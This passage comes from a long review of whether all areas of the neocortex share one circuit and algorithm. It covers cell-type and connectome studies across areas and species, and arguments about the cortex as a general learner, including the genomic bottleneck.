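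They suggested that the cortex instead contains a range of computational building blocks, rather like the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Their candidates included classifying patterns, holding information in working memory, routing signals, putting actions in order, and binding a value to a variable, as in working out who did what to whom. They compared the cortex to a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of similar blocks that engineers can set up to do different jobs.

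The proposal by Marcus and colleagues fits the disappointing record of single-algorithm theories, and it explains why there is some evidence for each of normalisation, sequence memory and prediction. Its weakness is that researchers can easily add another building block whenever a new task appears. The proposal is more a research programme than a tested list.

It can also be hard to say whether a circuit runs one algorithm or two. In a loop of cells that excite one another, a net gain of 0.8 amplifies an input, but once the input stops, the activity fades quickly, from 100 to 80, 64 and 51 in successive steps. With a gain of 0.99, it falls only to 99, 98 and 97, so the same loop can serve as a short-term memory. Someone could call this one algorithm with an adjustable setting or two building blocks that share a circuit. The dispute can be settled only if both sides agree in advance what may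 vary between areas within one algorithm.

One fair test would let only the inputs and learned synaptic strengths vary between cortical areas. If a single model then predicted recordings from every area as well as specialised models did, that would be strong evidence for one algorithm. If it did so only in sensory areas, motor and prefrontal cortex would need at least one other algorithm.

Experimenters could also disturb the same part of the circuit in several areas. If Sst cells subtract predictions everywhere, silencing them should affect errors in the same way in each area. The evidence so far is mixed. Westerberg and colleagues found no subtraction by interneurons in visual cortex, while Granier and colleagues cite one type of Sst cell that carries a strong error-correction signal in the parietal cortex of mice.

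Wiring data can still help decide between theories that predict different wiring. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* (2021) used simulations to test whether a map of every connection in layer 4 of mouse somatosensory cortex could show which of several proposed circuits had produced it. Simple statistics of the map were enough to identify the right circuit more than 90 percent of the time, even when the map contained many errors.

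A large collaboration has started on a narrower version of the question. Through OpenScope, an Allen Institute programme in Seattle that runs experiments for outside scientists, Aizenbud and colleagues plan to show animals several kinds of mismatch: an image out of sequence, a missing image, and a scene that doesn't move as the animal's own movements predict. The aim, according to OpenScope's *Experimental Plan*, is to find out whether these engage shared or distinct mechanisms. If different cells and layers respond to each kind, then even prediction in sensory cortex is several computations. If the same cells respond to all of them, the next step would be to look for the same mechanism in areas that receive less direct sensory input.

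## Cell types and wiring compared across areas, 2003 to 2026

Theories that the whole cortex performs one computation, such as predictive coding and divisive normalisation, assume that V1, motor cortex and prefrontal cortex contain much the same circuit. When Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge proposed their circuit in 1989, nobody could compare many areas in detail. Researchers have since measured the shapes of neurons in many areas and gene activity in millions of cells, and have traced the synapses in a few small blocks of tissue.

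### Larger cells and slower activity towards the front

Around 2000, Guy Elston and colleagues injected dye into pyramidal cells in layer 3 of macaque cortex and counted their spines, the small knobs on dendrites that receive most of the cells' excitatory synapses. Elston's 2003 review reported that the cells were smallest in V1, grew larger along the chain of visual areas, and were largest in prefrontal cortex, where an average cell had more than ten times as many spines on the dendrites around its cell body as one in V1. Elston took this as evidence against a uniform circuit and suggested that it might help explain what prefrontal cortex can do.

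The gradient varies among mammals. In 2017 Joshua Gilman, Jennifer Luebke and colleagues compared V1 with frontal cortex in monkeys and mice. The pyramidal cells of the two areas differed greatly in the monkeys but only slightly in the mice.

Activity also lasts longer towards the front of a monkey's brain. In 2014 John Murray and colleagues gathered recordings from monkeys waiting for a task to begin, and measured how long a neuron kept firing faster than usual. These fluctuations faded in under 100 milliseconds in sensory areas but lasted about 300 milliseconds in anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain.

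Stronger excitation could explain the slower activity, because a higher loop gain makes activity fade more slowly:

duration = duration without the loop / (1 − loop gain)

If activity would fade in 20 milliseconds without the loop, a gain of 0.75 stretches this to 80 milliseconds, and a gain of 0.93 to about 290. More spines mean more excitatory synapses and so, other things being equal, a higher gain. In 2015 Rishidev Chaudhuri, Xiao-Jing Wang and colleagues tested this idea in a model of 29 macaque areas. They gave each area the same local circuit but made excitation stronger where cells have more spines. The model's sensory areas responded briefly, while activity in its frontal areas lasted much longer. Other modellers now treat the gradient as an established property. *Distributed and dynamical communication*, for example, includes it in a simulation of how the frontal eye fields and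 the visual area V4 interact during attention.

Changing a single strength parameter can make copies of one circuit behave very differently. This supports the case for a shared structure but weakens the case for a shared computation, because a circuit that loses its input within 80 milliseconds can't maintain a plan.

### Circuits without a clear layer 4

The usual circuit diagram comes from V1, which has unusually densely packed cells and distinct layers. *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* (Beul and Hilgetag, 2015) uses the rodent literature to sketch a circuit for the opposite extreme, agranular frontal cortex.

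Their main clue came from a 2011 experiment by Dennis Kätzel, Gero Miesenböck and colleagues, who used light to make inhibitory cells fire in slices of mouse cortex and recorded which excitatory cells responded. Inhibition within a layer was similar in V1, somatosensory cortex and motor cortex, but inhibition between layers differed. In V1 it linked all the layers. Somatosensory cortex lacked the link between layer 2/3 and the deep layers, and motor cortex had no substantial inhibition between layers.

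Beul and Hilgetag left inhibition between layers out of their sketch of the agranular circuit, so inhibitory cells act only within their own layers. Excitatory cells in the upper layers contact both excitatory and inhibitory cells in the lower layers, and excitatory cells in the lower layers contact both types in the upper layers. They found the result "strikingly similar" to the simplified diagram of 1989, and thought it could still amplify weak inputs and keep activity under control.

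The similarity holds for excitation but is weaker for inhibition. The 1989 model had one inhibitory population that acted on both superficial and deep pyramidal cells, whereas the agranular sketch needs a separate one for each. Some of the evidence is also limited. The connections Beul and Hilgetag left out include one that no study they found had looked for, and part of their evidence comes from the entorhinal cortex, which lies outside the neocortex proper. They also acknowledge that differences in cell shape could have skewed the comparison of the three mouse areas.

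Data from monkeys are scarcer still. *Agranular frontal cortical microcircuit underlying cognitive control in macaques* describes a first draft of the circuit that is far from complete. Most earlier work on monkey frontal cortex had focused on the superficial layers of areas that do have a layer 4, so the draft is based on the assumption that connections within the deep layers follow the same pattern as those near the surface.

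### The hidden layer 4 of motor cortex

Agranular cortex may have a layer 4 after all. A stain shows where cells are dense or sparse, so it can miss a layer whose cells look like those around it. In *A genuine layer 4 in motor cortex with prototypical synaptic circuit connectivity*, Yamawaki, Borges and colleagues (2014) instead looked for cells with the connections typical of layer 4.

They had a good idea of where to look. A gene called *Rorb* is most active in layer 4 of somatosensory cortex, and there is a thinner, weaker band of *Rorb* activity in mouse motor cortex, about a third of the way down. The team tested cells from this band in the forelimb area for four features of layer 4 in sensory cortex:

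1. Strong input from the thalamus. The team used a virus to make thalamic axons sensitive to light, then switched them on while recording from cells at different depths. Input from the main motor part of the thalamus peaked in the band.
2. Output to layers 2 and 3, with little coming back. The upward connection was nearly four times as strong as the downward one.
3. Little input from other cortical areas. Axons from motor cortex in the opposite hemisphere excited cells above the band strongly and cells within it only weakly.
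4. Little output to other cortical areas. Tracers injected elsewhere in the cortex labelled relatively few cells in the band.

The cells passed all four tests. A later recording study, *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, fits the third result. When researchers stimulated a mouse's paw, activity in motor cortex dipped at the depth where layer 4 should be, as expected if these cells get little input from somatosensory cortex.

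Layer 4 of motor cortex differs somewhat from the sensory version. Its cells are shaped like pyramidal cells and send a weaker signal upwards than those in neighbouring somatosensory cortex. They also receive input from a second part of the thalamus, in a pattern that resembles secondary somatosensory cortex more than primary. Still, the finding that motor cortex has a layer 4 removes one of the best-known objections to a common circuit, at least in mice.

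*Layer 4 of mouse neocortex differs in cell types and circuit organization* compares V1 with somatosensory cortex. Nearly all the excitatory cells in layer 4 of V1 were pyramidal, while most of those in somatosensory cortex were stellate. The Sst interneurons in V1 were Martinotti cells, which typically send their axons up to layer 1, and they received no detectable excitation from neighbouring cells. Those in somatosensory cortex were of another type, and their neighbours did excite them. The study proposes that each pairing of an excitatory type with an inhibitory type is a building block and that areas combine these blocks in different ways, which would make the standard unit smaller than the whole circuit.

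### Themes and variations

In a broader 2015 review, *The neocortical circuit: themes and variations*, Kenneth Harris and Gordon Shepherd, two members of Yamawaki's team, argued that cortical areas are serially homologous. Biologists use this term for repeated parts of one body, such as vertebrae. A neck vertebra and a lower-back vertebra develop from the same plan and have matching parts, but those parts differ in size and function.

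According to Harris and Shepherd, the IT, PT and CT classes of pyramidal cell each have typical connections. IT cells, for example, connect widely with one another and excite PT cells, which rarely excite IT cells in return. They found this pattern in every area with enough data, and proposed that variations in it adapt each area to the kind of information it handles.

This claim is more careful than saying that every area is the same, and it is easier to test. If an area lacked one of the main classes, or if its PT cells mainly drove its IT cells, the account would be wrong about that area. In 2015, though, most of the evidence came from the sensory and motor cortex of rodents. Researchers needed a way to identify the same cell classes in any area without relying on how the layers looked under a stain.

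### The same 24 subclasses in eight human areas

Researchers can compare cortical areas by the gene activity of their cells. A neuron's nucleus contains RNA copies of the genes it is using, so researchers can sequence the RNA from single nuclei and sort the cells by their active genes. Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, did this for more than 1.1 million nuclei from five people who had died without known brain disease. The nuclei came from eight areas: motor, somatosensory, auditory and visual cortex, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and two association areas in the temporal and parietal lobes.

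The team had earlier divided the cells of motor cortex into 24 subclasses, nine of excitatory neurons, nine of inhibitory neurons and six of non-neuronal cells. All eight areas contained all 24 subclasses. Motor and anterior cingulate cortex are both agranular, meaning they lack a distinct layer 4, yet both contained cells of the layer 4 type, so the presence of these cells in agranular cortex is not unique to mice.

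The labeling method partly accounts for this result. The team labeled each nucleus with the motor cortex subclass it most resembled, so they could see if a familiar subclass was missing from an area but could not easily detect an entirely new one. A second analysis is a better check because it grouped the cells from all the areas afresh. It produced 153 finer types, most of which also occurred in every area.

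The proportions of cell types varied widely between areas. Layer 4 type cells made up about 3 percent of excitatory neurons in anterior cingulate cortex and as much as 30 percent elsewhere. The layer 5 cells that send output below the forebrain ranged from 0.1 percent of excitatory neurons in V1 to 5 percent in anterior cingulate cortex. V1 has many cells for receiving signals from the thalamus and very few for sending commands to the brainstem, which makes sense for an area at the start of the visual pathway.

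Inhibitory neurons varied much less. Most develop in a separate part of the embryonic brain and migrate into the cortex, so the gradients that mark out areas may affect them less. Their arrangement can still differ between areas. *Multimodal laminar characterization of visual areas along the cortical hierarchy* compares stained sections from four human visual areas. A stain for Pvalb cells distinguished the areas better than stains for cell bodies or nerve fibres did.

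An area's position predicted its gene activity better than its function did. Excitatory cells became steadily less alike with distance across the cortical sheet, and cells from motor and somatosensory cortex, which are adjacent but have different functions, were intermingled in the analysis. This pattern makes more sense if differences in gene activity are largely left over from chemical gradients in the embryo, such as that of FGF8, than if they mainly reflect different computations.

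### V1 as the exception

V1 does not fit the gradient. Its cells differed from those of other areas more than its position at the back of the brain would predict. Of the 153 cell types, 92 were unusually common or rare in V1, compared with 17 in a typical area. All but one of the layer 4 types identified in V1 were largely confined to it, as were several of its Sst types. Most areas had two excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one, but V1 had 4.5, and its layer 6 had ten.

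In human V1, two streams of signals from the thalamus end in separate parts of layer 4, and Jorstad and colleagues found different excitatory cell types concentrated in each part. So the thinner layers of V1 are not simply copies made of the same cells. They could still repeat the usual connections, as Douglas and Martin suggested, because cells with different active genes could have the same pattern of connections.

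V1 may be an exception only in certain mammals. Jorstad and colleagues note that it is also distinctive in other primates and in some other mammals that combine signals from two eyes, but that in mice it is much like the rest of the cortex. A circuit diagram from cat or monkey V1 may therefore be an unusually poor guide to other areas, and a diagram from mouse V1 may be somewhat better.

### Areas as mixtures

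Early comparisons in mice made areas look more different than they are. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared V1 with a motor area near the front of the brain. The two areas shared almost all their fine inhibitory types, but most fine excitatory types appeared in only one area. Nobody could tell from two distant samples whether those types belonged to a single area or spread over a wider region.

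Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, covered the areas in between. They sequenced RNA in thin brain slices, which preserves each cell's position, and kept the cost down by reading only 104 genes chosen to distinguish cell types. They mapped about 4.2 million cortical neurons in one hemisphere from each of nine mice.

None of the fine excitatory types was confined to a single area, and each typically occurred in six to 12 of the 37 areas the team examined. Areas differed instead in their mixture of types, which often changed abruptly at the borders anatomists had already drawn. When the team divided the cortex into small blocks, a computer program correctly identified a block's area from its mixture 69 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the labels were shuffled.

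Areas with similar mixtures of cell types also tend to be strongly connected. The visual and auditory areas formed one such group, and the somatosensory and motor areas another. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "wire-by-similarity". They stress that it describes whole areas and doesn't follow from individual cells connecting preferentially to cells of their own type.

### What changes when the eyes are gone

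The team then tested how much the mixture in V1 depends on vision. They removed both eyes from four mice the day after birth, and four weeks later mapped the cortex of these mice and of four sighted littermates.

Removing the eyes changed the mix of cell types in V1 without creating or eliminating any type. Sixteen types became more or less common there, and those that increased were mostly types usually found in the areas on either side of visual cortex. The mice already had their cortical neurons at birth, so many existing cells probably developed differently.

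| Score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Sighted mice | Mice without eyes |
|---|---|---|
| V1 matched to normal V1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| V1 matched to the visual area at its side | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| V1 matched to the visual area nearer the midline | 0.83 | 0.89 |

V1 became more like its neighbouring areas but remained clearly recognisable. The change extended across all of V1, so it wasn't just a shift in the border.

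In 2013 Shen-Ju Chou and colleagues genetically removed the fibres that run from the thalamus to V1, and the distinction between V1 and the higher visual areas disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fibres themselves establish V1 and that activity from the eyes then makes it more distinct. The same may be true of A1, which kept some of its layout in Sur's rewired ferrets.

The result supports both sides of the argument over blindness. Some of what makes V1 different is a response to input, as Bedny would expect. But a V1 that never received a signal from the eyes didn't become a different kind of cortex, at least in its cells, as Makin and Krakauer would expect. The result doesn't show what the area computed, and a study of mice can't test whether V1 processes grammar in blind people.

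### A cubic millimetre of wiring

Two areas could have identical cells that are connected differently. To compare their wiring, researchers need to trace the connections, which are too fine for an ordinary microscope. In 1979 Francis Crick used a request for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons as an example of asking for the impossible.

Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close to meeting it. The project, called MICrONS, took several steps:

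1. Researchers showed a mouse film clips and artificial patterns while a microscope recorded about 76,000 excitatory neurons.
2. They removed that part of the brain and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick. People worked in shifts around the clock for 12 days to watch over the cutting machine.
3. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over six months, producing two petabytes of images.
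4. Neural networks traced the cells from slice to slice and found the synapses, and people corrected the tracing of selected neurons.
5. The team matched the traced cells to the recorded ones.

The finished map contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. It covers part of V1 and parts of three neighbouring visual areas. Automatic tracing makes many errors, so the map's long-range connections are reliable only for the small fraction of neurons whose tracing has been corrected.

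*Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, a companion study to the map, uses a neural network trained on the recordings to work out what each cell responds to. Excitatory cells that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, across layers and both within V1 and between visual areas. A Hebbian rule would produce this pattern, because cells that respond alike are often active together. But a finished map can't show how the pattern arose, and the connections could have come first and led the cells to share inputs.

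Other companion studies found that many inhibitory cells connect preferentially to certain cell types, a preference missing from the 2004 map of cat V1.

### How few areas anyone has mapped

Chen and colleagues analyzed 37 areas. The MICrONS map covers parts of four of them, all visual, in one mouse, so it can't show whether motor or prefrontal cortex follows the same wiring diagram.

Researchers have made a few large maps of other areas. In 2024 Meike Sievers, Moritz Helmstaedter and colleagues released a reconstruction of a column in the whisker area of mouse somatosensory cortex. That year, Alexander Shapson-Coe, Jeff Lichtman and colleagues published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The tissue contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Most connected pairs of neurons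 shared only one synapse, but a few shared more than 50.

Researchers have also reconstructed much smaller blocks from several other areas. No map of motor or prefrontal cortex on the scale of MICrONS seems to have appeared by late 2026. The areas with detailed maps are mostly sensory, where a common circuit was most likely to begin with. The human sample comes from one area, and no comparable sample exists from a second.

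### Mouse and human connections

Comparing species is another way to test the circuit, because the longer a feature has survived in separate lineages, the more likely it is to be essential.

Some connections are much the same in mice and people. *Comparing mouse and human brains* (Wong, Chou and colleagues, 2023) discusses recordings that Mean-Hwan Kim and colleagues made in human tissue left over from surgery. When a pyramidal cell fired repeatedly, its synapses onto Pvalb cells usually weakened with each impulse, while those onto Sst cells strengthened, as in rodents. Pvalb cells therefore respond mainly to the start of a burst of activity, and Sst cells respond more as it continues.

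In 2022 Sahil Loomba, Helmstaedter and colleagues compared small electron-microscope reconstructions of cortex from mice, macaques and people. Inhibitory interneurons make up a larger share of cells in human cortex than in mouse cortex, but the balance of excitatory and inhibitory synapses on pyramidal cells differed far less between species. The extra interneurons mostly inhibited one another, so human pyramidal cells did not receive much more inhibition.

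Excitatory connections may also differ. *Of mice and men* simulated discs of mouse and human layers 2 and 3 with the same radius. The human disc was more than four times as thick but contained fewer neurons, because human cells are larger and further apart. Its pyramidal cells still formed strongly connected groups. But the simulation counted a possible connection wherever an axon came within two micrometres of a dendrite, and many axons and dendrites that close have no synapse between them.

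### What remains of the 1989 circuit

In 2014, David Godlove, Jeffrey Schall and colleagues came closest to repeating the 1989 experiment in agranular cortex. They recorded through all the layers of the supplementary eye field, a frontal area, while a macaque saw a flash. After an initial response, many cells stopped firing, and the suppression peaked later in the superficial layers than in the deep ones.

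This is the same order that the 1989 team found in cat V1, but the match isn't exact. Godlove and colleagues recorded firing after a visual stimulus, while the 1989 team recorded inhibition inside cells after an electrical pulse. Godlove's team also found that excitation began in layers 3 and 5 together, and concluded that the usual circuit is modified in important ways in this area.

The idea that most excitation comes from other cortical cells has held up best, particularly within the superficial layers. The return path from deep to superficial cells looks less general. *In vitro characterization of intrinsic properties and local synaptic inputs* reports that superficial cells in macaque motor cortex received strong input only from their own layers, while layer 5 cells received it from a wide range of depths. Mouse motor cortex is similar. This pattern seems at odds with strong loops between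 deep and superficial layers, although it fits Harris and Shepherd's view that PT cells send little excitation back.

Pvalb, Sst and VIP cells have different targets and respond at different times, and the reach of inhibition between layers varies from area to area, so the 1989 model's single inhibitory population is no longer tenable. The model was still right about the overall balance, in that inhibition closely accompanies excitation. Some areas lack a visible layer 4, but this was never a problem for the model because it combined layer 4 cells with the superficial ones.

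### Settings or designs

Whether cortical areas have one design or several depends partly on which differences count as settings of a shared design. Spine numbers, the strength of excitation and the proportions of cell classes are clearly settings, because each can vary smoothly without adding or removing a part. Most of the measured differences are of this kind. They often form gradients across the cortex, and input can alter some of them, as it did in the mice without eyes.

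A missing connection is harder to classify. Motor cortex's missing inhibition between layers could be treated as a connection set to zero, but if any connection can be set to zero, every possible circuit is a setting of one design, and the claim that areas share a design is empty. The different Sst cells in layer 4 of mouse V1 and somatosensory cortex, and the special cell types of human V1, look more like exchanged or added parts, but they are still variations within a shared plan because the main subclasses around them are the same.

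The evidence therefore favours one basic design, with large adjustments everywhere and some substitutions. The evidence is strongest for the list of cell classes, where researchers have compared many areas with one method, and much weaker for wiring. Even if areas share a design, settings such as connection strength can matter as much as the components. In the macaque model, the same circuit passed a signal on quickly in visual cortex but held it in frontal cortex, because the frontal cells excited one another more strongly.

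## The argument from a uniform cortex to a general learner, 2004 to 2026

Several writers have argued that the cortex is a general learner because it has one basic design with many adjustable settings. Most write for readers outside neuroscience. They care about the question partly because the answer affects how hard it would be to build an intelligent machine.

### From Hawkins to Byrnes

Jeff Hawkins popularised the argument in *On Intelligence* (2004), which turned Mountcastle's cautious hypothesis into the claim that every area runs a common algorithm. Hawkins also gave a reason why one algorithm might be enough. Zhu (2020), in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, quotes a passage in which Hawkins points out that most things consist of smaller things that regularly occur together. For example, notes form phrases that make up songs, and letters form words that make up sentences. An algorithm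 that found such groups, and then groups of groups, could learn about music, language or houses with no built-in knowledge of any of them.

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) extended the idea from the cortex to the whole brain. Cannell's universal learning machine starts with a learning algorithm, a reward system and a rough bias towards some kinds of model, and has to learn nearly everything else. Cannell compares the cortex to a set of general-purpose processors, and the basal ganglia to a control unit that learns which of them should exchange signals. A brain with 100 cortical modules would have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible routes between them, so it could form a new combination for a new task such as reading. Cannell calls the adult mind "99.999% a cultural/memetic construct", meaning that nearly all its information comes from experience and from other people.

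Zhu gave more weight to the possibility that cortical tissue contains several ready-made genetic programmes, with visual input triggering one and sound another. Stem cells similarly start out much alike and specialise in response to their surroundings. In that case, A1 in the rewired ferrets might have switched on an inherited visual programme instead of learning to process vision. Zhu once thought the brain probably worked roughly this way, but came to favour a general learner, mainly because of progress in AI.

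Steven Byrnes has developed the argument furthest, and has changed his mind about parts of it. In *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity*, Byrnes (2020) tried to fit ten computations listed by Marcus, Marblestone and Dean into a single cortical algorithm. The post now opens with a warning that it contains mistakes and confusions, and that Byrnes keeps it online only for historical interest.

Byrnes gives his current position in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its output is no use to the animal until that part has learned something. He compares such a part to an artificial neural network that starts with random connections, or to a blank flash drive. He thinks that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum.

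Genes still specify how these parts learn, how their large pieces connect, and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the parts are not blank slates. Byrnes thinks cortical uniformity is "basically right" in the sense that a researcher who thoroughly understood one area would be well on the way to understanding any other.

### The argument in steps

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs like this:

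1. All areas of the neocortex share the same basic structure.
2. Because they share a structure, they share a learning rule.
3. The rule is general, so it can produce skills in many unrelated domains.
4. People acquire most of their intelligence through this rule.
5. Therefore a simple general learner can be intelligent.

There is good evidence that cortical areas share the same main classes of cell, but much less that they share the same wiring. Jorstad and colleagues found the same 24 subclasses of cell in all eight human cortical areas they examined.

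Byrnes adds an argument from the edges of the neocortex, where six layers gradually give way to the three layers of older cortex. A programmer can gradually shrink part of a learning network and still have a working learner at every stage, but can't turn a sorting program into one for logic puzzles through small changes that each leave something useful. Byrnes therefore thinks the gradual changes in the cortex look like adjustments to one learner. The comparison is suggestive, but a gradual change can also produce a new function, as when a slightly higher loop gain turns an amplifier into a short-term memory.

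### From a shared structure to a shared rule

The weakest step is the inference from a shared structure to a shared learning rule. Nobody has measured, in many cortical areas and under the same conditions, how synapses change. Even within one pyramidal cell, the learning rule can depend on where a synapse is.

Cannell and Zhu both try to support the step by pointing out that, in simulations, many different learning algorithms trained on natural images or sounds develop features like those of cells in sensory cortex. Cannell calls this a "computational proof" that the cortex has one learning algorithm, but it weakens the case for one. If several rules all produce edge detectors, then finding edge detectors in both V1 and rewired A1 can't show that the two areas use the same rule.

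Byrnes argues instead that it makes no sense to accept uniformity and reject learning from scratch. Adult areas do very different things, he reasons, so if they all run much the same algorithm, learning must account for the differences. This argument is sound if "uniformity" already means a shared algorithm, but it fails if we know only that the areas look alike. Genes could give areas with the same layout different connection strengths, or Zhu's triggered programmes could be real.

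The wider case for a general learner could hold even if the cortex doesn't use a single learning algorithm. Byrnes says that 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would still count as learning from scratch, although he doubts that the cortex is like that. A brain with several learning rules could also be very general, but it would be poor evidence that a *simple* learner can be intelligent.

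### How general the rule could be

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that every learning method does badly on some kind of data. A general learner can therefore only be one whose inductive biases suit a wide range of real problems.

Byrnes thinks such biases exist and are simple. Examples are that patterns tend to recur, that they are often local in space and time, and that things are often made of other things. His best example is quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing our ancestors had to deal with. Evolution is unlikely to have supplied a special mechanism for it, and it is more likely that physicists used abilities that apply very broadly. But physicists also had centuries of mathematics, instruments and written argument, so the example is better evidence of what people can learn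 within a culture than of what one brain's learning rule could find by itself.

Cannell and Zhu also point to unusual senses. Some blind people have learned to use a device that turns a camera image into a pattern felt on the tongue. Others make clicks and listen to the echoes, and in 2011 Lore Thaler and colleagues found that two blind echolocators used visual cortex to process them. People did not evolve to sense the world in these ways, so their brains must be flexible. But echoes carry information about the location and shape of objects, which visual cortex normally processes anyway. Makin and Krakauer would say that it was performing its usual function with input from a different sense. Grammar processing in the visual cortex of people born blind would be a better example of generality, if that disputed interpretation of the evidence holds up.

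### What animals and people are born with

The main opposing tradition holds that evolution built much of the mind out of specialised parts. In a passage Cannell quotes, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs". Their examples include programs for recognising faces, finding food and choosing a mate. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise argued that the mind has much inborn structure.

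Cosmides and Tooby also argued that any general learner needs inborn standards of success. Learning by trial and error requires some way of telling success from failure, and what counts as success differs between problems such as choosing food and choosing a mate. An animal that has to learn from experience that leopards are dangerous may also be killed the first time it meets one.

A commenter on Cannell's essay raised more specific objections. Specialised regions sit in much the same places in different people and even in different species. Damage to one region can take away a single ability, such as recognising faces, and other regions often can't fully replace it. Cannell correctly replied that damage to hardware also destroys whatever software was stored there, so the effects of an injury don't show whether an ability was inborn or learned. But Cannell went too far in calling the ferrets,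 the tongue device and the echolocators "decisive" against inborn cortical modules, because the ferret experiments tested only whether one sensory area could process another sense.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from genes rather than clever learning algorithms. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them.

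He explains these abilities with two imaginary species. One performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, and the other starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. If both end up equally capable, the first will usually outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month. Learning is an advantage only when it leads to better results than inheritance could. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but every individual has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

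Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as one thing. Walking at birth and fleeing from a hawk are inborn, but they could depend on the brainstem and spinal cord while the cortex still starts out useless. Rats without a neocortex keep most of their inherited behaviour, which supports his objection. Learning could even produce an instinctive behaviour. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird would learn to sing by trial and error, and every normal member of the species would end up with much the same song.

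Newborns ought to provide a direct test, but it is hard to carry out. Byrnes cites a 2023 review in which Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argue that the cortex has no control over a baby's movements at birth and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond. Other evidence is less reliable. Two well-known books report that newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue, but flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out their tongues. By three months a baby has been awake for about four million seconds, so even a very early ability may have been learned.

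The monkeys' preference for faces could likewise come from below the cortex. Zador's other good example is the hippocampus. Rat pups already form place cells when they first leave the nest, so the tendency to make a map is inborn, though the map itself depends on where they go. This fits Zador's argument, but it also fits Byrnes's definition, which lets genes specify the architecture of a learning system. They really disagree only about whether the cortex does anything useful before it has learned, and nobody has settled that.

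People plausibly learn most of what they know, since nobody is born able to read or do algebra. It is much less certain that they learn it through one cortical rule. A person learning algebra also uses the hippocampus to remember the lesson, and probably dopamine and the basal ganglia to find out which methods work.

### Counting the bits in the genome

Both sides of this dispute argue from the small size of the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record. The genome can therefore hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to about a gigabyte, roughly an hour of streaming video.

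The brain has some 100 trillion synapses. To list them one by one, a genome would have to record which neuron each synapse contacts. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion, so the full list would need 3,700 trillion bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador puts the gap at a factor of a million or more, slightly more than his own figures give.) Even one bit per synapse would need 16,000 times the capacity of the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body.

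The calculation comes out very differently for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and nearly the same wiring in every individual.

| | Most the genome can hold | Needed to list every connection |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | about 200 million bits | about 90,000 bits |
| Human | about 6.2 billion bits | about 3,700 trillion bits |

Cannell takes the genome's limited space as a reason to believe that the brain relies on learning. If genes can't specify the whole adult brain, experience must supply the rest, and repeating a simple module is the way to build a large cortex with the fewest genetic instructions. Byrnes applies the same limit to granule cells. The cerebellum has tens of billions of them, and he doubts that genes could determine exactly which nearby fibres each one contacts. If those contacts are partly random, the cells that receive the granule cells' signals must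 learn what the signals mean before they can use them.

Zador starts from the fact that many animals are competent at birth. Their genes can't specify every connection in the brain, so the genes must encode compact rules for making connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a genomic bottleneck and suspects that it is useful, because rules short enough to fit in the genome are more likely to work in new situations. He thinks the canonical cortical circuit may be one of these rules.

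Zador's group later tested whether a small set of rules could contain a skill as well as a layout. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, used two artificial networks. The larger one recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths. The smaller one played the part of the genome and had only 1,973. The method worked as follows:

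1. The team gave every neuron in the larger network a label of ten binary digits.
2. The smaller network read the labels of two neurons and produced a strength for the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair filled in the whole larger network.
3. The larger network practised the task for a while, which improved its connections.
4. The team adjusted the smaller network so that it would produce something closer to the improved connections, and began again.

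At the end, a larger network built from its "genome" recognised 94 percent of digits before any training, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 98 percent after full training. When the team cut the smaller network to 613 numbers, it still recognised 79 percent before training.

These results undermine the inference from a small genome to an empty cortex, because a short description can contain a working skill. But the networks shrank the description only about 300-fold or 1,000-fold, while a human genome would need to shrink it nearly 600,000-fold. Step 4 also passes learned improvements into the next "genome", which real inheritance doesn't do. In a network that classified photographs, the inherited connections improved initial performance but didn't speed up later learning.

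Shuvaev and colleagues point out that repeating a column saves space in the genome, but that a repeated module can't by itself hold specialised knowledge, such as how to build a spider's web. A small genome therefore favours repeated circuits whatever they compute. This is another explanation for a uniform cortex, and it doesn't require a general learning rule.

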